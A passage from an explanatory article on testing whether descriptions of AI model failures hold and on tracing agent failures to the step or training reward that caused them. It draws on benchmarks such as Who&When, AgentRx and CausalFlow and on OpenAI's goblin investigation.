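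A feature can also stand in for the real cause. The x coordinate predicted the detector's success only because it reflected distance at one fixed camera position, so the same rule would be meaningless on another road. In the second scenario, the best success rule and the best failure rule both required a time after 7:30 and any weather except "neutral", so those two conditions cannot separate success from failure. The rules differ in distance, and the success rule also restricts the car model.

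The refund agent's "partial refund" condition could be misleading in the same way. Perhaps customers who return part of an order tend to do so weeks later, when the exchange rate has changed. If the shop's data omit the time since purchase, a rule learner will choose "partial refund" instead. The rule would still help staff decide which requests to take over, as long as customers kept behaving the same way, but developers who relied on it would look for the fault in the wrong part of the software.

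### From the simulator to the road

A rule learned in a simulator may describe a weakness of the simulated images. The detector in the 2019 study was trained on 10,000 images from the same game used for the tests, and the researchers did not check the rules on photographs. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) reran selected simulated tests with a real autonomous vehicle on a track. This is the most direct check, but it is slow and expensive.

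Searching existing recordings for scenes that fit the rule takes fewer resources. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) uses the Scenic program itself as the search query. An algorithm compares the query with labels that give the position and behaviour of each vehicle in a video. On 20 videos of real driving, it gave the right answer for 16, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5, two general models from 2024 that watched the videos. Its mistakes came from wrong labels, such as one that described a car as switching from a left turn to a right turn. The search slows down sharply as the number of vehicles grows, and with eight it ran out of time.

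The check also requires running a detector on the matching scenes, which the researchers did not do. A developer could then compare the detector's failure rate on those scenes with its rate on the rest of the recordings. If the search finds no matching scenes, the rule remains untested outside the simulator, and the developer may need to record some.

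## Testing whether the description is true

A description can fit every failure in a group and still be false, because the model may get most other cases of the same kind right, as *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) points out. To test a description, developers collect new cases that fit it, including cases the search did not pick, and compare the model's accuracy on them with its overall accuracy.

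Developers have to choose the new cases without looking at the model's answers. This takes an extra step if the description names a mistake, such as "converts the price at today's exchange rate", because a refund request alone doesn't show whether the agent will make it. The developers first state the condition under which they expect the mistake, such as a purchase in a foreign currency. They then select requests that meet this condition and count how many the agent gets wrong and how many of those errors match the description.

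### The performance gap

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, define the performance gap as

gap = accuracy on all cases − accuracy on the cases that fit the description

They count a description as true if the model's accuracy on the matching cases is lower than its overall accuracy by more than a threshold τ, which they set to 0.2. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time overall would have to be right less than 60% of the time on the matching cases.

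A threshold of 0.2 doesn't suit every model. If a model fails on 2% of all cases and on 12% of those that fit a description, it fails six times as often there, but the gap is only 0.10, which is below the threshold. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for vision models, instead tests whether errors become more frequent as cases fit the description more strongly. For example, if the refund agent applies today's exchange rate, it should fail more often the further the rate has moved since the purchase.

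### How often people's descriptions were true

Johnson and colleagues used the performance gap to test whether groups of errors lead people to true descriptions. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five objects to study: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. An error was a photograph in which the model missed the object. Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, supplied 20 slices each. Domino groups examples by content and type of error, while PlaneSpot uses the tested model's internal activations and confidence. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more groups by drawing errors at random.

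Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of photographs, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at 20 photographs and wrote one description of where the model does badly. Three different students described each group, which gave 180 descriptions, including 120 for the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot.

To check a description, the researchers used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to rank other photographs of the same object. They went through the top of the ranking by hand and kept up to 40 that fitted the description. They then compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs that best matched the object's name alone. They found fewer than 15 fitting photographs for 44 descriptions, so they scored only the other 136.

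Of those, 70 (51%) were true. The first column of figures in the table shows the result for each source, and the other two show the results when the researchers changed how they chose photographs.

| Source of the group | True descriptions, main check | Compared with all photographs of the object | Also with a different ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
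| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All groups | 51% | 37% | 68% |

In the main check, Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. Even so, about a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were false. A developer who acted on one of these might collect more training data for a weakness the model does not have.

The share of true descriptions also depended heavily on how they were checked. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first, and these are easier for the model. The model recognised the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that best matched the name, but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Comparing the photographs CLIP picks as matches with the whole collection therefore hides some real weaknesses. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing the comparison photographs in the same way as the matching ones. The three sources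 ranked in the same order under all three checks, so their ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

Individual verdicts are even less certain, because some are based on as few as 15 photographs. A model that gets 8 of 15 right could have a true accuracy from about 30% to 75%.

### Convincing groups and conflicting readings

The study also showed that a description that fits most of a group of failures is no more likely to be true than one that fits only some of it. For the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of photographs that fitted a description had almost no relationship to whether it was true (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the descriptions were true, compared with 61% of all descriptions of those slices.

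Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the programs look for errors. Suppose a program collects 20 photographs of giraffes next to zebras, and the model missed the giraffe in nearly all of them. The description "giraffes with zebras" fits all 20, but the model may have recognised the giraffe in hundreds of similar photographs that the program left out.

People also draw different conclusions from the same slice. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the 40 slices, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 12 slices, all three descriptions were different. One person's description is therefore a weak basis for action, even if the slice looks obvious to that person. Asking several people produces more candidate descriptions, and the developers can test each one.

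The participants were students who knew some machine learning, and the photographs showed familiar objects. Experts who know their own data well might do better. The study also tested people's descriptions rather than those of a language model.

### Finding all the cases that fit

Looking only at the top of a ranking can miss many matching cases. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which instead labels every text in a dataset. In the paper's example, a developer suspects that a filter for toxic comments wrongly flags harmless comments about Muslims. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that refer to Muslims indirectly.

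The developer gives SemSlicer the criterion "Muslim", and the program turns it into a yes-or-no question about whether a text is related to Muslims. A language model can refine the question, and the developer can edit it. SemSlicer then picks a few varied texts, eight in the researchers' tests, and has a strong language model answer the question for each. The texts and their answers serve as examples for a smaller, cheaper model, which answers the question for every text in the dataset. Every text with the answer "yes" goes into the slice, whether or not the filter handled it correctly.

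The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 slices with known members, from four datasets. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both wrongly included and missed texts. The best fully automatic version averaged 71.6%, and a version in which a person helped write the question averaged 75.9%. Labelling 6,000 comments for one criterion cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

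An F1 score of 72% was enough to find large weaknesses, though it sounds too low for a reliable test. The tested models did significantly worse on 7 of the 26 true slices than on the whole dataset. Testing on SemSlicer's versions of the slices revealed all seven, with one false alarm. For comments about disabled people, SemSlicer's F1 score was only 67.4%, yet the hate-speech detector's measured accuracy was 48.7%, close to the 47.3% on the true slice and far below the 69.4% on the whole dataset.

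Wrongly included cases usually make a weakness look smaller, and they could hide a small one. Suppose the invented refund agent fails on 55% of foreign-currency requests and 20% of all requests, but 30% of the requests in the foreign-currency slice don't involve foreign currency. If the agent fails on 20% of those, the slice's measured failure rate is 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 20% = 44.5%. The gap from the overall rate shrinks from 35 percentage points to 24.5.

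Reading some of the selected cases can also show that the criterion was wrong. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher actually wanted texts about power imbalance, and a new slice with that criterion fitted much better.

### Fresh cases for the refund agent

Suppose a search program produced the refund shop's 80 foreign-currency requests, and the agent failed on 60 of them, or 75%. The developers then draw 40 new foreign-currency requests at random from the shop's records, and the agent fails on 22, or 55%. With only 40 requests, the true failure rate is uncertain, and a standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of about 40% to 69%.

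The agent fails on 20% of requests overall, so the gap in success rates is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. Even at the lower end of the range, the gap would be about 0.20. So the description holds, but the shop should expect the agent to fail on roughly half of these requests, not three quarters.

The drop comes from selection. The developers chose this description because its failure rate was high, and the highest of several measured rates is usually partly due to luck. The search also favoured requests similar to earlier failures, which probably matters more here. If the true rate were 55%, a random sample of 80 requests would contain 60 or more failures less than once in a thousand tries, so luck alone is a poor explanation.

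Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how large the effect can be. They took answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to 115 questions about documents and split them into two parts. In the first part, they compared error rates for 34 properties of the questions and documents and found a difference of at least 10 percentage points for 20 of them. Only three of the 20 also reached that threshold in the second part. One of the largest differences, a lower error rate on documents dense with names, shrank from 36 points to 5.

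Near-copies can hide this kind of shrinkage. If the search produced ten versions of one coat refund request, and the developers use five to write the description and five to test it, the test result will look better than it should. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) avoids a similar problem by keeping all answers to the same prompt on one side of the split. The shop's developers should do the same with all versions of a request.

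A failed test doesn't prove a description is false, because small samples miss real weaknesses. In simulations with 80 cases to find a pattern and 80 to confirm it, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a true 15-point difference only 8.7% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points before they confirmed it 80% of the time. Testing one description chosen in advance is easier. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the refund agent fails more often than its usual 20%, the developers need about 15 fresh requests if the true failure rate is 55%, about 65 if it is 35%, and about 140 if it is 30%.

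### Testing many descriptions at once

Developers usually test a list of descriptions, and the longer the list, the more false descriptions pass by chance. They commonly accept a description if its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme by chance, is no more than 5%. If they test 20 descriptions and none is true, they should expect 20 × 0.05 = 1 to pass. If the tests are also independent, the probability that at least one passes is 64%.

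The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by tightening the requirement. The developers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest position r for which

p(r) ≤ q × r / L

Here p(r) is the p-value in position r, L is the number of descriptions tested, and q is the average share of false findings the developers will tolerate among the descriptions they accept. They accept the first r descriptions. In an invented example with 20 descriptions and q = 0.05, the four smallest p-values are 0.000001, 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. All four would pass the plain 5% rule, but the corrected limits for these positions are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so only the first two pass. The foreign-currency description passes easily because, if the agent failed on these requests at its usual rate of 20%, the probability of 22 or more failures in 40 would be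 about one in a million.

The correction must count every description the developers tested, including those they dropped. It also assumes that they decided in advance how many cases to run. If they check the results after every batch and stop as soon as a description passes, false descriptions will pass more often.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, use e-values to allow testing in batches. They convert each p-value into

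E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that they choose beforehand. Large values are evidence for the description, and the values from successive batches can be multiplied. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an E of 5, and two such batches give 25. At the end, the developers accept the k descriptions with the highest values, for the largest k that satisfies

k × E(k) / K ≥ 1 / α

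Here E(k) is the k-th highest value, K is the number of descriptions, and α is again the tolerated share of false findings. With 20 descriptions and α = 0.10, a description needs an E of at least 200 to pass on its own. If five pass together, each needs at least 40.

Madras and colleagues tried several methods in which a language model probes another model and reports patterns without a statistical test. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. After trying to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries, they estimate that 40% to 95% of the patterns were false, depending on the method. Using half the queries for a separate test with e-values reduced that share to about the 10% they were aiming for, but also reduced the number of true patterns found by an average of 36%. Their method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss because it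 does not require the number of descriptions in advance.

These patterns cover behaviour in general, not only failures. The replications used the same kind of prompts as the discoveries, so a pattern that passes may still not hold for other kinds of prompts.

### Sibling tasks

Developers may not have 40 matching cases for an agent, since each case needs its own files, tools and checker. ProbeAgent therefore tests its explanations on sibling tasks, which share the trigger of the original failure. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an agent analyses a CSV file and stops without saving the result. A sibling task might ask it to query a database and save the answer as a JSON file. The trigger in both tasks is having to deliver a file after a computation.

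Each sibling must pass the same admission test as ProbeAgent's other tasks. The same agent then attempts it, normally three times. An LLM judge reads each trace and decides whether the original error recurred. An unrelated failure, such as a wrong calculation, does not count. The result is the share of siblings in which the error recurred at least once. The table shows the decision rule and the outcomes for the 119 explanations that ProbeAgent tested.

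| Siblings tested | Siblings in which the error recurred | Verdict | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three | At least two thirds | Agent behaviour | 20 |
| At least three | Some, but fewer than two thirds | Weak | 26 |
| At least three | None | Task-specific | 48 |
| Fewer than three | Any number | Unverified | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and only 21% met the criterion. The search budget ran out before another 120 could be tested. Of ProbeAgent's 565 final groups, 404 have no sibling test linked to them, and only 33 have the verdict "agent behaviour". Most of its descriptions are therefore still hypotheses about when an agent fails, even if they describe the original failure accurately.

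### What recurrence does and does not show

If an error doesn't recur in any sibling, the trigger is probably not enough to produce it reliably. The explanation of the original run may still be right. For example, the agent may have forgotten to save its file but do so only occasionally. If it makes an error in 10% of attempts, there is a 39% chance that the error won't recur in three attempts at each of three siblings. The explanation may also have named the wrong trigger, or the sibling may have lost a detail that mattered. Three siblings are therefore too few to justify the label "task-specific", and developers should keep a record of such failures in case they return.

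An agent can receive the "agent behaviour" verdict without making the error on most attempts, because a sibling counts if the error recurs in just one of three attempts. An agent that makes the error in a third of its attempts would meet the criterion with three siblings about 79% of the time. An error that frequent is still worth fixing.

Recurrence also doesn't prove that the trigger causes the error. An agent that often forgets to save files might do so whether or not a computation comes first. The decision rule can't rule this out because it uses only tasks that contain the trigger. Developers can add a control by removing the trigger and keeping the rest of the task the same. For the refund agent, they could run a failed euro request and its contrast case in the shop's own currency several times each.

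*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses edits like this to check explanations of a language model's behaviour. An explanation counts as supported if the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs, and as refuted if it does not. In one example, a model explaining a function that produces random numbers works through each step correctly, then states the wrong range about 87% of the time. Because the model sometimes gets the range right without an edit, a single correct answer after an edit would prove little, so the test has to compare rates.

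The sibling verdicts also depend on the LLM judge. A program cannot just compare error names, because different names may describe the same failure. But a judge that is told which error to look for may report it when it is absent. If the judge wrongly reported a recurrence in 5% of attempts, 37% of the explanations that never recurred in nine attempts would move out of the "task-specific" category, mostly into "weak". Huang and colleagues had people check ProbeAgent's descriptions, but report no such check of the recurrence verdicts.

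Pope and colleagues treat their judge as a noisy measuring instrument when they test sentences about how a language model has changed, for example after an edit to its knowledge. The judge sees one sentence and one answer, without knowing which version of the model wrote the answer. It then uses the sentence to score which version the answer fits better. A sentence passes only if the scores separate the two versions on new prompts, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For one set of prompts, 41 of 135 sentences about knowledge editing passed on average.

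ProbeAgent's users could use this design by mixing traces from control tasks with the sibling traces, without telling the judge which is which. If the judge reports the error nearly as often in the control traces as in the sibling traces, either the judge is unreliable or the trigger makes little difference. Reading a few traces by hand would show which explanation is right.

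## Tracing a failure to the step or the training signal that caused it

Once a description of a failure has passed its tests, developers know when the agent fails. To repair the agent, they also need the root cause, which is the earliest step, component or training signal whose correction would have prevented the failure. They have to find where in the run the agent first went wrong, and then why.

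Suppose the invented refund agent handles a returned coat in six steps. It (1) reads the request, (2) looks up the order, (3) asks a tool for the exchange rate without giving a date, (4) converts the price, (5) pays the refund and (6) writes to the customer. The tool returns today's rate, so the customer receives the wrong amount. The symptom appears in step 5, when the payment differs from the reference, but there the agent only paid what it had calculated. The root cause within the run is the missing date in step 3.

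The trace doesn't show why the agent left out the date. The agent's instructions may never mention a date, the tool may treat it as optional, or training may have rewarded short tool calls.

### Defining the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave researchers a first benchmark for the question of where. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each run, three experts recorded which agent was responsible, at which step, and why. The target is the earliest decisive error:

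Δ(t) = 1 if the original run fails and the run with step t corrected succeeds, otherwise 0

root-cause step = the smallest t for which Δ(t) = 1

The corrected run keeps everything before step t, replaces the mistake at t and assumes correct actions afterwards. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in every run decisive, even one the agent later fixed on its own. In practice, the experts read the logs and judged which mistake had led to the failure, without rerunning anything. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

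Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same steps. When it read the whole trace at once, it named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases on average, but it found the exact step less often than random guessing would. It found the step most often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but it was still right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for guessing. On the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, no method found the right step in more than a few cases.

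The predictions were more useful when combined across runs. For the one hand-built system, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer who only wants to know which agent to work on first can tolerate many wrong predictions about single runs.

MAST, a taxonomy also from 2025, sorts the failures of such systems into 14 modes, grouped by whether they arise in design, coordination or verification. It gives developers a vocabulary for describing patterns across many runs. But *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) points out that MAST has no labels for the step at which a particular run failed.

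### Mistaking the symptom for the cause

In *AGENTTRACE*, Wang (2026) gave 550 traces of failed runs to GPT-4 and asked it to identify the root-cause step. It was right 68.5% of the time. Of its 173 mistakes, 82 (47.4%) chose the step where the error became visible. In one trace, GPT-4 chose the step where a test crashed, but the cause was two steps earlier, when a coding agent typed one equals sign where a comparison needs two. A reviewing agent had approved the code before the test ran.

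The failures in this test are artificial. A program generated a correct run of 8 to 15 steps, inserted a bug at a chosen step, changed the later steps to show the consequences, and checked that removing the bug prevented the error. The cause of each failure is therefore certain, which is rarely true of real runs. But the bugs follow a pattern, with 60% of them in step 2 or 3.

Wang's own tool, AgentTrace, works backwards from the visible error and ranks the earlier steps with a fixed formula. It found 94.9% of the bugs, and 87.3% when it used only the position of each step and ignored everything the agents had written. The second result probably reflects where the generator tends to place bugs, although Wang argues, plausibly, that early decisions also do the most damage in real systems.

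The 47.4% figure also depends on the set-up. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the prompt told it where the run had failed, which may have made it more likely to choose that step. But newer systems, including the one Barke and colleagues built, still make the same kind of mistake.

### Checking each step against rules

Barke and colleagues look for the first failure that the agent does not recover from, which can differ from its first mistake. In one Who&When run, experts had blamed an early error, but the coordinating agent got past it by handing the job to a different agent. The run became unrecoverable only after a later error involving a file that did not exist.

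The researchers collected 170 failed runs: 39 from retail customer service, 42 from cloud-computing incident handling, 44 from web and file tasks, and 45 from a mix of earlier collections. Annotators marked every failure in each run, picked the critical one and assigned it to one of nine categories. The counts below correspond to the published percentages and leave one run unaccounted for.

| What happened at the critical step | Invented refund example | Runs |
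|---|---|---|
| Misread a tool's output | Takes a price in euros for the shop's currency | 52 |
| Broke the instructions or the plan | Skips a required confirmation | 41 |
| Lacked information from the user | The customer never gives an order number | 21 |
| Invented or dropped information | Makes up a purchase date | 17 |
| Misunderstood the user's goal | Plans an exchange instead of a refund | 13 |
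| Ran into a safety or access block | The payment site refuses the agent | 10 |
| Met a system failure | The exchange-rate service is down | 8 |
| Had no tool for the request | The customer wants cash | 6 |
| Made an invalid tool call | Leaves out a required field | 1 |

Their tool, AgentRx, first has a language model write constraints, each with a condition for when it applies and a test. For the refund agent, one could be:

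IF the step requests an exchange rate for a refund THEN the date must be the date of purchase

Some constraints come from the tools' specifications and the written policy, if there is one, and hold for the whole run. The model writes others as it goes through the trace. For example, after a tool returned a list of T-shirts, AgentRx wrote a constraint that recounted the available shirts and compared the total with the number the agent had told the customer. Ordinary code checks the constraints that involve exact values, and a language model checks the rest. AgentRx records every violation with its evidence. A judge model then reads the trace, the violations and a checklist of questions about the nine categories, and names the critical step and its category. The judge may disregard a violation that the rest of the trace explains.

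The table compares AgentRx with the same judge, GPT-5, working from the trace and the list of categories alone.

| Source of the runs | Median steps | Correct step: judge alone → AgentRx | Correct category: judge alone → AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service | 36 | 29.9% → 42.7% | 30.8% → 47.0% |
| Cloud incidents | 3 | 80.2% → 82.5% | 58.7% → 65.9% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% → 36.4% | 35.6% → 46.2% |
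| Earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% → 61.5% | 46.7% → 59.3% |

AgentRx finds the step about seven percentage points more often on average. Even this figure is somewhat inflated, because Barke and colleagues tried several versions and the table gives the best result for each measure. On the cloud incidents, the version with the highest step accuracy used the checklist but no constraints.

In a third of the retail failures, the agent lacked information from the user. AgentRx labelled none of these correctly in the category-by-category results, which the averages don't show. One likely reason is that an agent can fail for lack of information without breaking any rule, so there may be no violation to find.

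A real violation can also lead the judge to blame the wrong step. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that belief. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked a request. AgentRx recorded the block, and the judge named it as the cause, although it was only a consequence of the earlier mistake. The refund developers would face the same problem if they had a constraint on the final payment but none on the exchange rate.

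### Searching long traces

A judge can also miss the cause because it stops reading too early. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, published by Scale AI in September, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the judge tools for opening and reading the records of a run. After its first answer, they prompt it three more times to challenge that answer and look at evidence it has not yet examined, a method they call Continual Search. For comparison, they start a second judge from the same first answer and only ask it to reconsider.

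Existing benchmarks had few very long records, so the researchers added 50 human-labelled failures whose records have a median length of 286,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's scores as the judge. Each benchmark has its own scoring method, so only the two scores within the same row are comparable.

| Benchmark | Median tokens | First answer | After Continual Search |
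|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix (the new one) | 286,000 | 0.471 | 0.608 |
| TRAIL | 100,000 | 0.482 | 0.543 |
| TELBench | 39,000 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| AgentRx, retail runs | 7,200 | 0.414 | 0.379 |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | 2,400 | 0.373 | 0.349 |

The method helped on long records but slightly hurt results on short ones, probably because the judge had already read the whole record the first time, so further prompting could only make it change its answer. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the score on Who&When fell from 0.516 to 0.437, a loss of ten runs out of 126.

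The evidence that searching itself helps is mixed. On MegaRCA-Mix, reconsidering alone raised Opus 4.8's score only to 0.479, but it raised GPT-5.5's from 0.356 to 0.569, the same gain as Continual Search. The gain on TELBench is two runs out of 33.

Rereading helped most with failures caused by faults in the benchmark, which accounted for some of the 50. Opus 4.8 recognised 5% of these on its first reading and 50% after one more turn, without a false alarm. The benchmark auditor by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues caught 83%, but about half of its alarms were false. Developers who trace causes can therefore expect to find some broken tests that their earlier checks missed.

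### Changing a step and running the rest again

All these methods only read the trace. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, intervene on it. For each step before the last one, a language model proposes three small corrections. CausalFlow puts one in place of the original step, leaves the earlier steps alone and works out everything that follows again. It then scores the step:

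R(i) = 1 if at least one correction to step i turns the failure into a success, otherwise 0

If several corrections to a step succeed, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the fewest words. In the coat example, adding the purchase date to the tool call would be such a repair.

Across four sets of tasks, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

| Tasks | Failed runs | Repaired | How CausalFlow determined the new outcome |
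|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 52.4% | A language model predicted it |
| Short Python programs | 488 | 41.2% | It ran the program |
| Difficult web questions | 146 | 21.9% | A language model predicted it |
| Medical web questions | 335 | 44.5% | A language model predicted it |

Only the programming tasks were actually rerun, so for the other three the "intervention" partly consists of more reading. The programming figure is also questionable because the reported passes and failures add up to more than the number of programs. When people checked 30 repairs from each set of web questions, they judged 90.9% and 86.2% of the clear cases correct, which would lower the repair rates to about 19.9% and 38.4%.

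The model that proposed the corrections could see the right answer but was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the success rate of individual proposals fell by 21 percentage points on the difficult web questions and by 6 on the medical ones. It hardly changed in mathematics and rose by 6 in programming. Some of the web corrections may therefore have worked because the answer leaked into the corrected step.

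Developers who only want a working result may sometimes do better without a local repair. A simpler method that criticises and rewrites the whole answer repaired 80.3% of the failed programs, but its changes were larger, so it is harder to tell from them which part was wrong.

A successful repair is stronger evidence of a cause than any reading of the trace, but it does not show which step was the root cause. In the coat example, adding the date in step 3 fixes the failure, but so does replacing the converted amount in step 4, which only corrects a consequence of the missing date. If repairs at several steps succeed, developers should look at the earliest of those steps.

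Chance can mislead them even then. Suppose the refund agent forgets the date in 80% of its runs. If the developers make an irrelevant change to step 1 and rerun the rest, the agent will still remember the date about one time in five. With three attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.8³, so step 1 would wrongly appear to have caused the failure about 49% of the time. CausalFlow's score includes no comparison with unchanged reruns. The developers can add one by restarting the run from the same point several times with the correction and several times without it.

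A failed repair is harder to interpret, because the proposed correction may have been poor or the run may contain a second error that would have made it fail anyway. For example, if the agent had also sent the money to the wrong card, correcting the date alone would not have prevented the failure.

Rerunning also requires an environment that developers can restore to the middle of a run, which is impossible if the agent has already paid a real customer. Reading works on any trace, and a language model can do it cheaply. The cheaper version of AgentRx costs about 18 cents per trace, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone. It makes sense to have a model read all the traces and name two or three suspect steps in each, then rerun a sample from those steps.

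### Who decides what the true cause was

An accuracy figure for any of these tools measures agreement with somebody's labels. Those labels come from very different procedures.

| Collection | Failed runs | Source of the labels | Did a changed run confirm them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Three experts reading | No |
| AgentRx | 170 | Annotators reading | No |
| ReCast-2K | 1,496 | LLM judges for 1,112 runs, people for 384 | No |
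| AgentTrace | 550 | A program that inserted the error | Yes |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | Researchers who inserted the error | Yes |

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to rank the steps of a trace, which required far more labelled failures than people could read. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore each picked the root-cause step of each failed run. All valid answers agreed for 766 runs, and two of the three agreed for another 346. People chose the step for the remaining 384.

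Agreement between models makes a label more credible, but the models may share a weakness, such as a tendency to pick the step where the failure becomes visible instead of the step that caused it. Each judge also read the whole trace at once, which was the least accurate way to find the responsible step in the original Who&When tests. When Jin and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.6 Luna this way, it matched the human labels on only 27.4% of the runs from automatically built systems and 18.4% of those from the hand-built one. Adding judges does not reliably help either. On TRAIL, Raj and colleagues found that a panel of four models scored 0.431, lower than the 0.482 of Opus 4.8 alone.

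Still, the labels contain real information. After training on them, ReCast found the step that the Who&When experts had chosen in 45.4% and 33.3% of runs, more often than any other method compared. The share of wrong labels remains unknown. To estimate it, someone would have to relabel a random sample of the 1,112 by hand or, better, rerun some of them with the suspected step corrected.

Inserted errors avoid this uncertainty. To build Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, researchers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. But these errors seem easier to find than natural ones. ReCast scored 91.4% on the text runs of Who&When Pro, though it had trained on other runs from the same collection. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such training, found 63.6% of the inserted errors when it read step by step, compared with 32.0% and 19.0% of the errors in the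 two parts of Who&When. Shorter traces account for some of the difference, since a random guess also succeeds more often on Who&When Pro. A tool chosen for its score on inserted errors will probably do much worse on a developer's own failures.

### From the run to the training signal

Knowing which step caused the failure does not explain why the agent took it. The refund developers can start with what they control. They can mention the purchase date in the instructions or make the tool require it, rerunning the failed requests with one change at a time. If neither change helps, the behavior may come from training, which usually only the model's developer can investigate.

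OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation in unusual detail. The behaviour was a growing tendency to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. It was harmless, but the same approach would suit a more serious failure.

People noticed the pattern first, and no test score had dropped. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to check for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include the word in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed a larger increase.

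The second analysis compared the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose from. One of them, Nerdy, instructed the model to be playful with language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the word had simply become fashionable on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

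The instruction to be playful could explain part of this, but not why the habit had grown from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and becomes more likely to produce those that receive high rewards. The researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

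This reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. The researchers tracked the rate of mentions during training with and without the instruction and found that it rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. They concluded that the habit had spread to answers given without the instruction. They also suspect a feedback loop, in which answers that mentioned creatures became examples for a later round of training and strengthened the habit. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, most of which were legitimate.

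OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and references to goblins reappeared in its output although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them when the model is used in Codex.

The explanation is convincing as a whole, but the evidence for its parts differs.

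| Link in the explanation | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions were concentrated in Nerdy | Counts of real responses | Measured |
| The reward favoured creature words | Scores for answers to the same task | Measured |
| Withdrawing Nerdy reduced mentions | Counts before and after | Tested by a change, without a control group |
| The reward made the habit grow | The scores, and rising mentions during training | Inferred |
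| The habit spread beyond Nerdy | Similar growth with and without the instruction | Inferred |
| Later training reinforced it | Creature words among the training examples | Inferred |

The similar growth in both conditions fits the idea of spreading, but another part of the training that encouraged mentions of creatures in general would produce the same pattern. Comparing rewards for answers to the same task, like reading a trace, only identifies a likely cause. The reward is a good candidate because favouring a word tends to make it more frequent. To test this, developers would train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the reward and one without, and count mentions of goblins in both conditions. OpenAI does not report such an experiment.

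The test would need less compute with a short training run or a smaller model, although a small model may not pick up the same habit. OpenAI's repairs will not replace the test, because OpenAI changed the reward and the training examples together. If a later model stops mentioning goblins, nobody will be able to tell from that alone which change was responsible.

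## Looking inside the model for the cause

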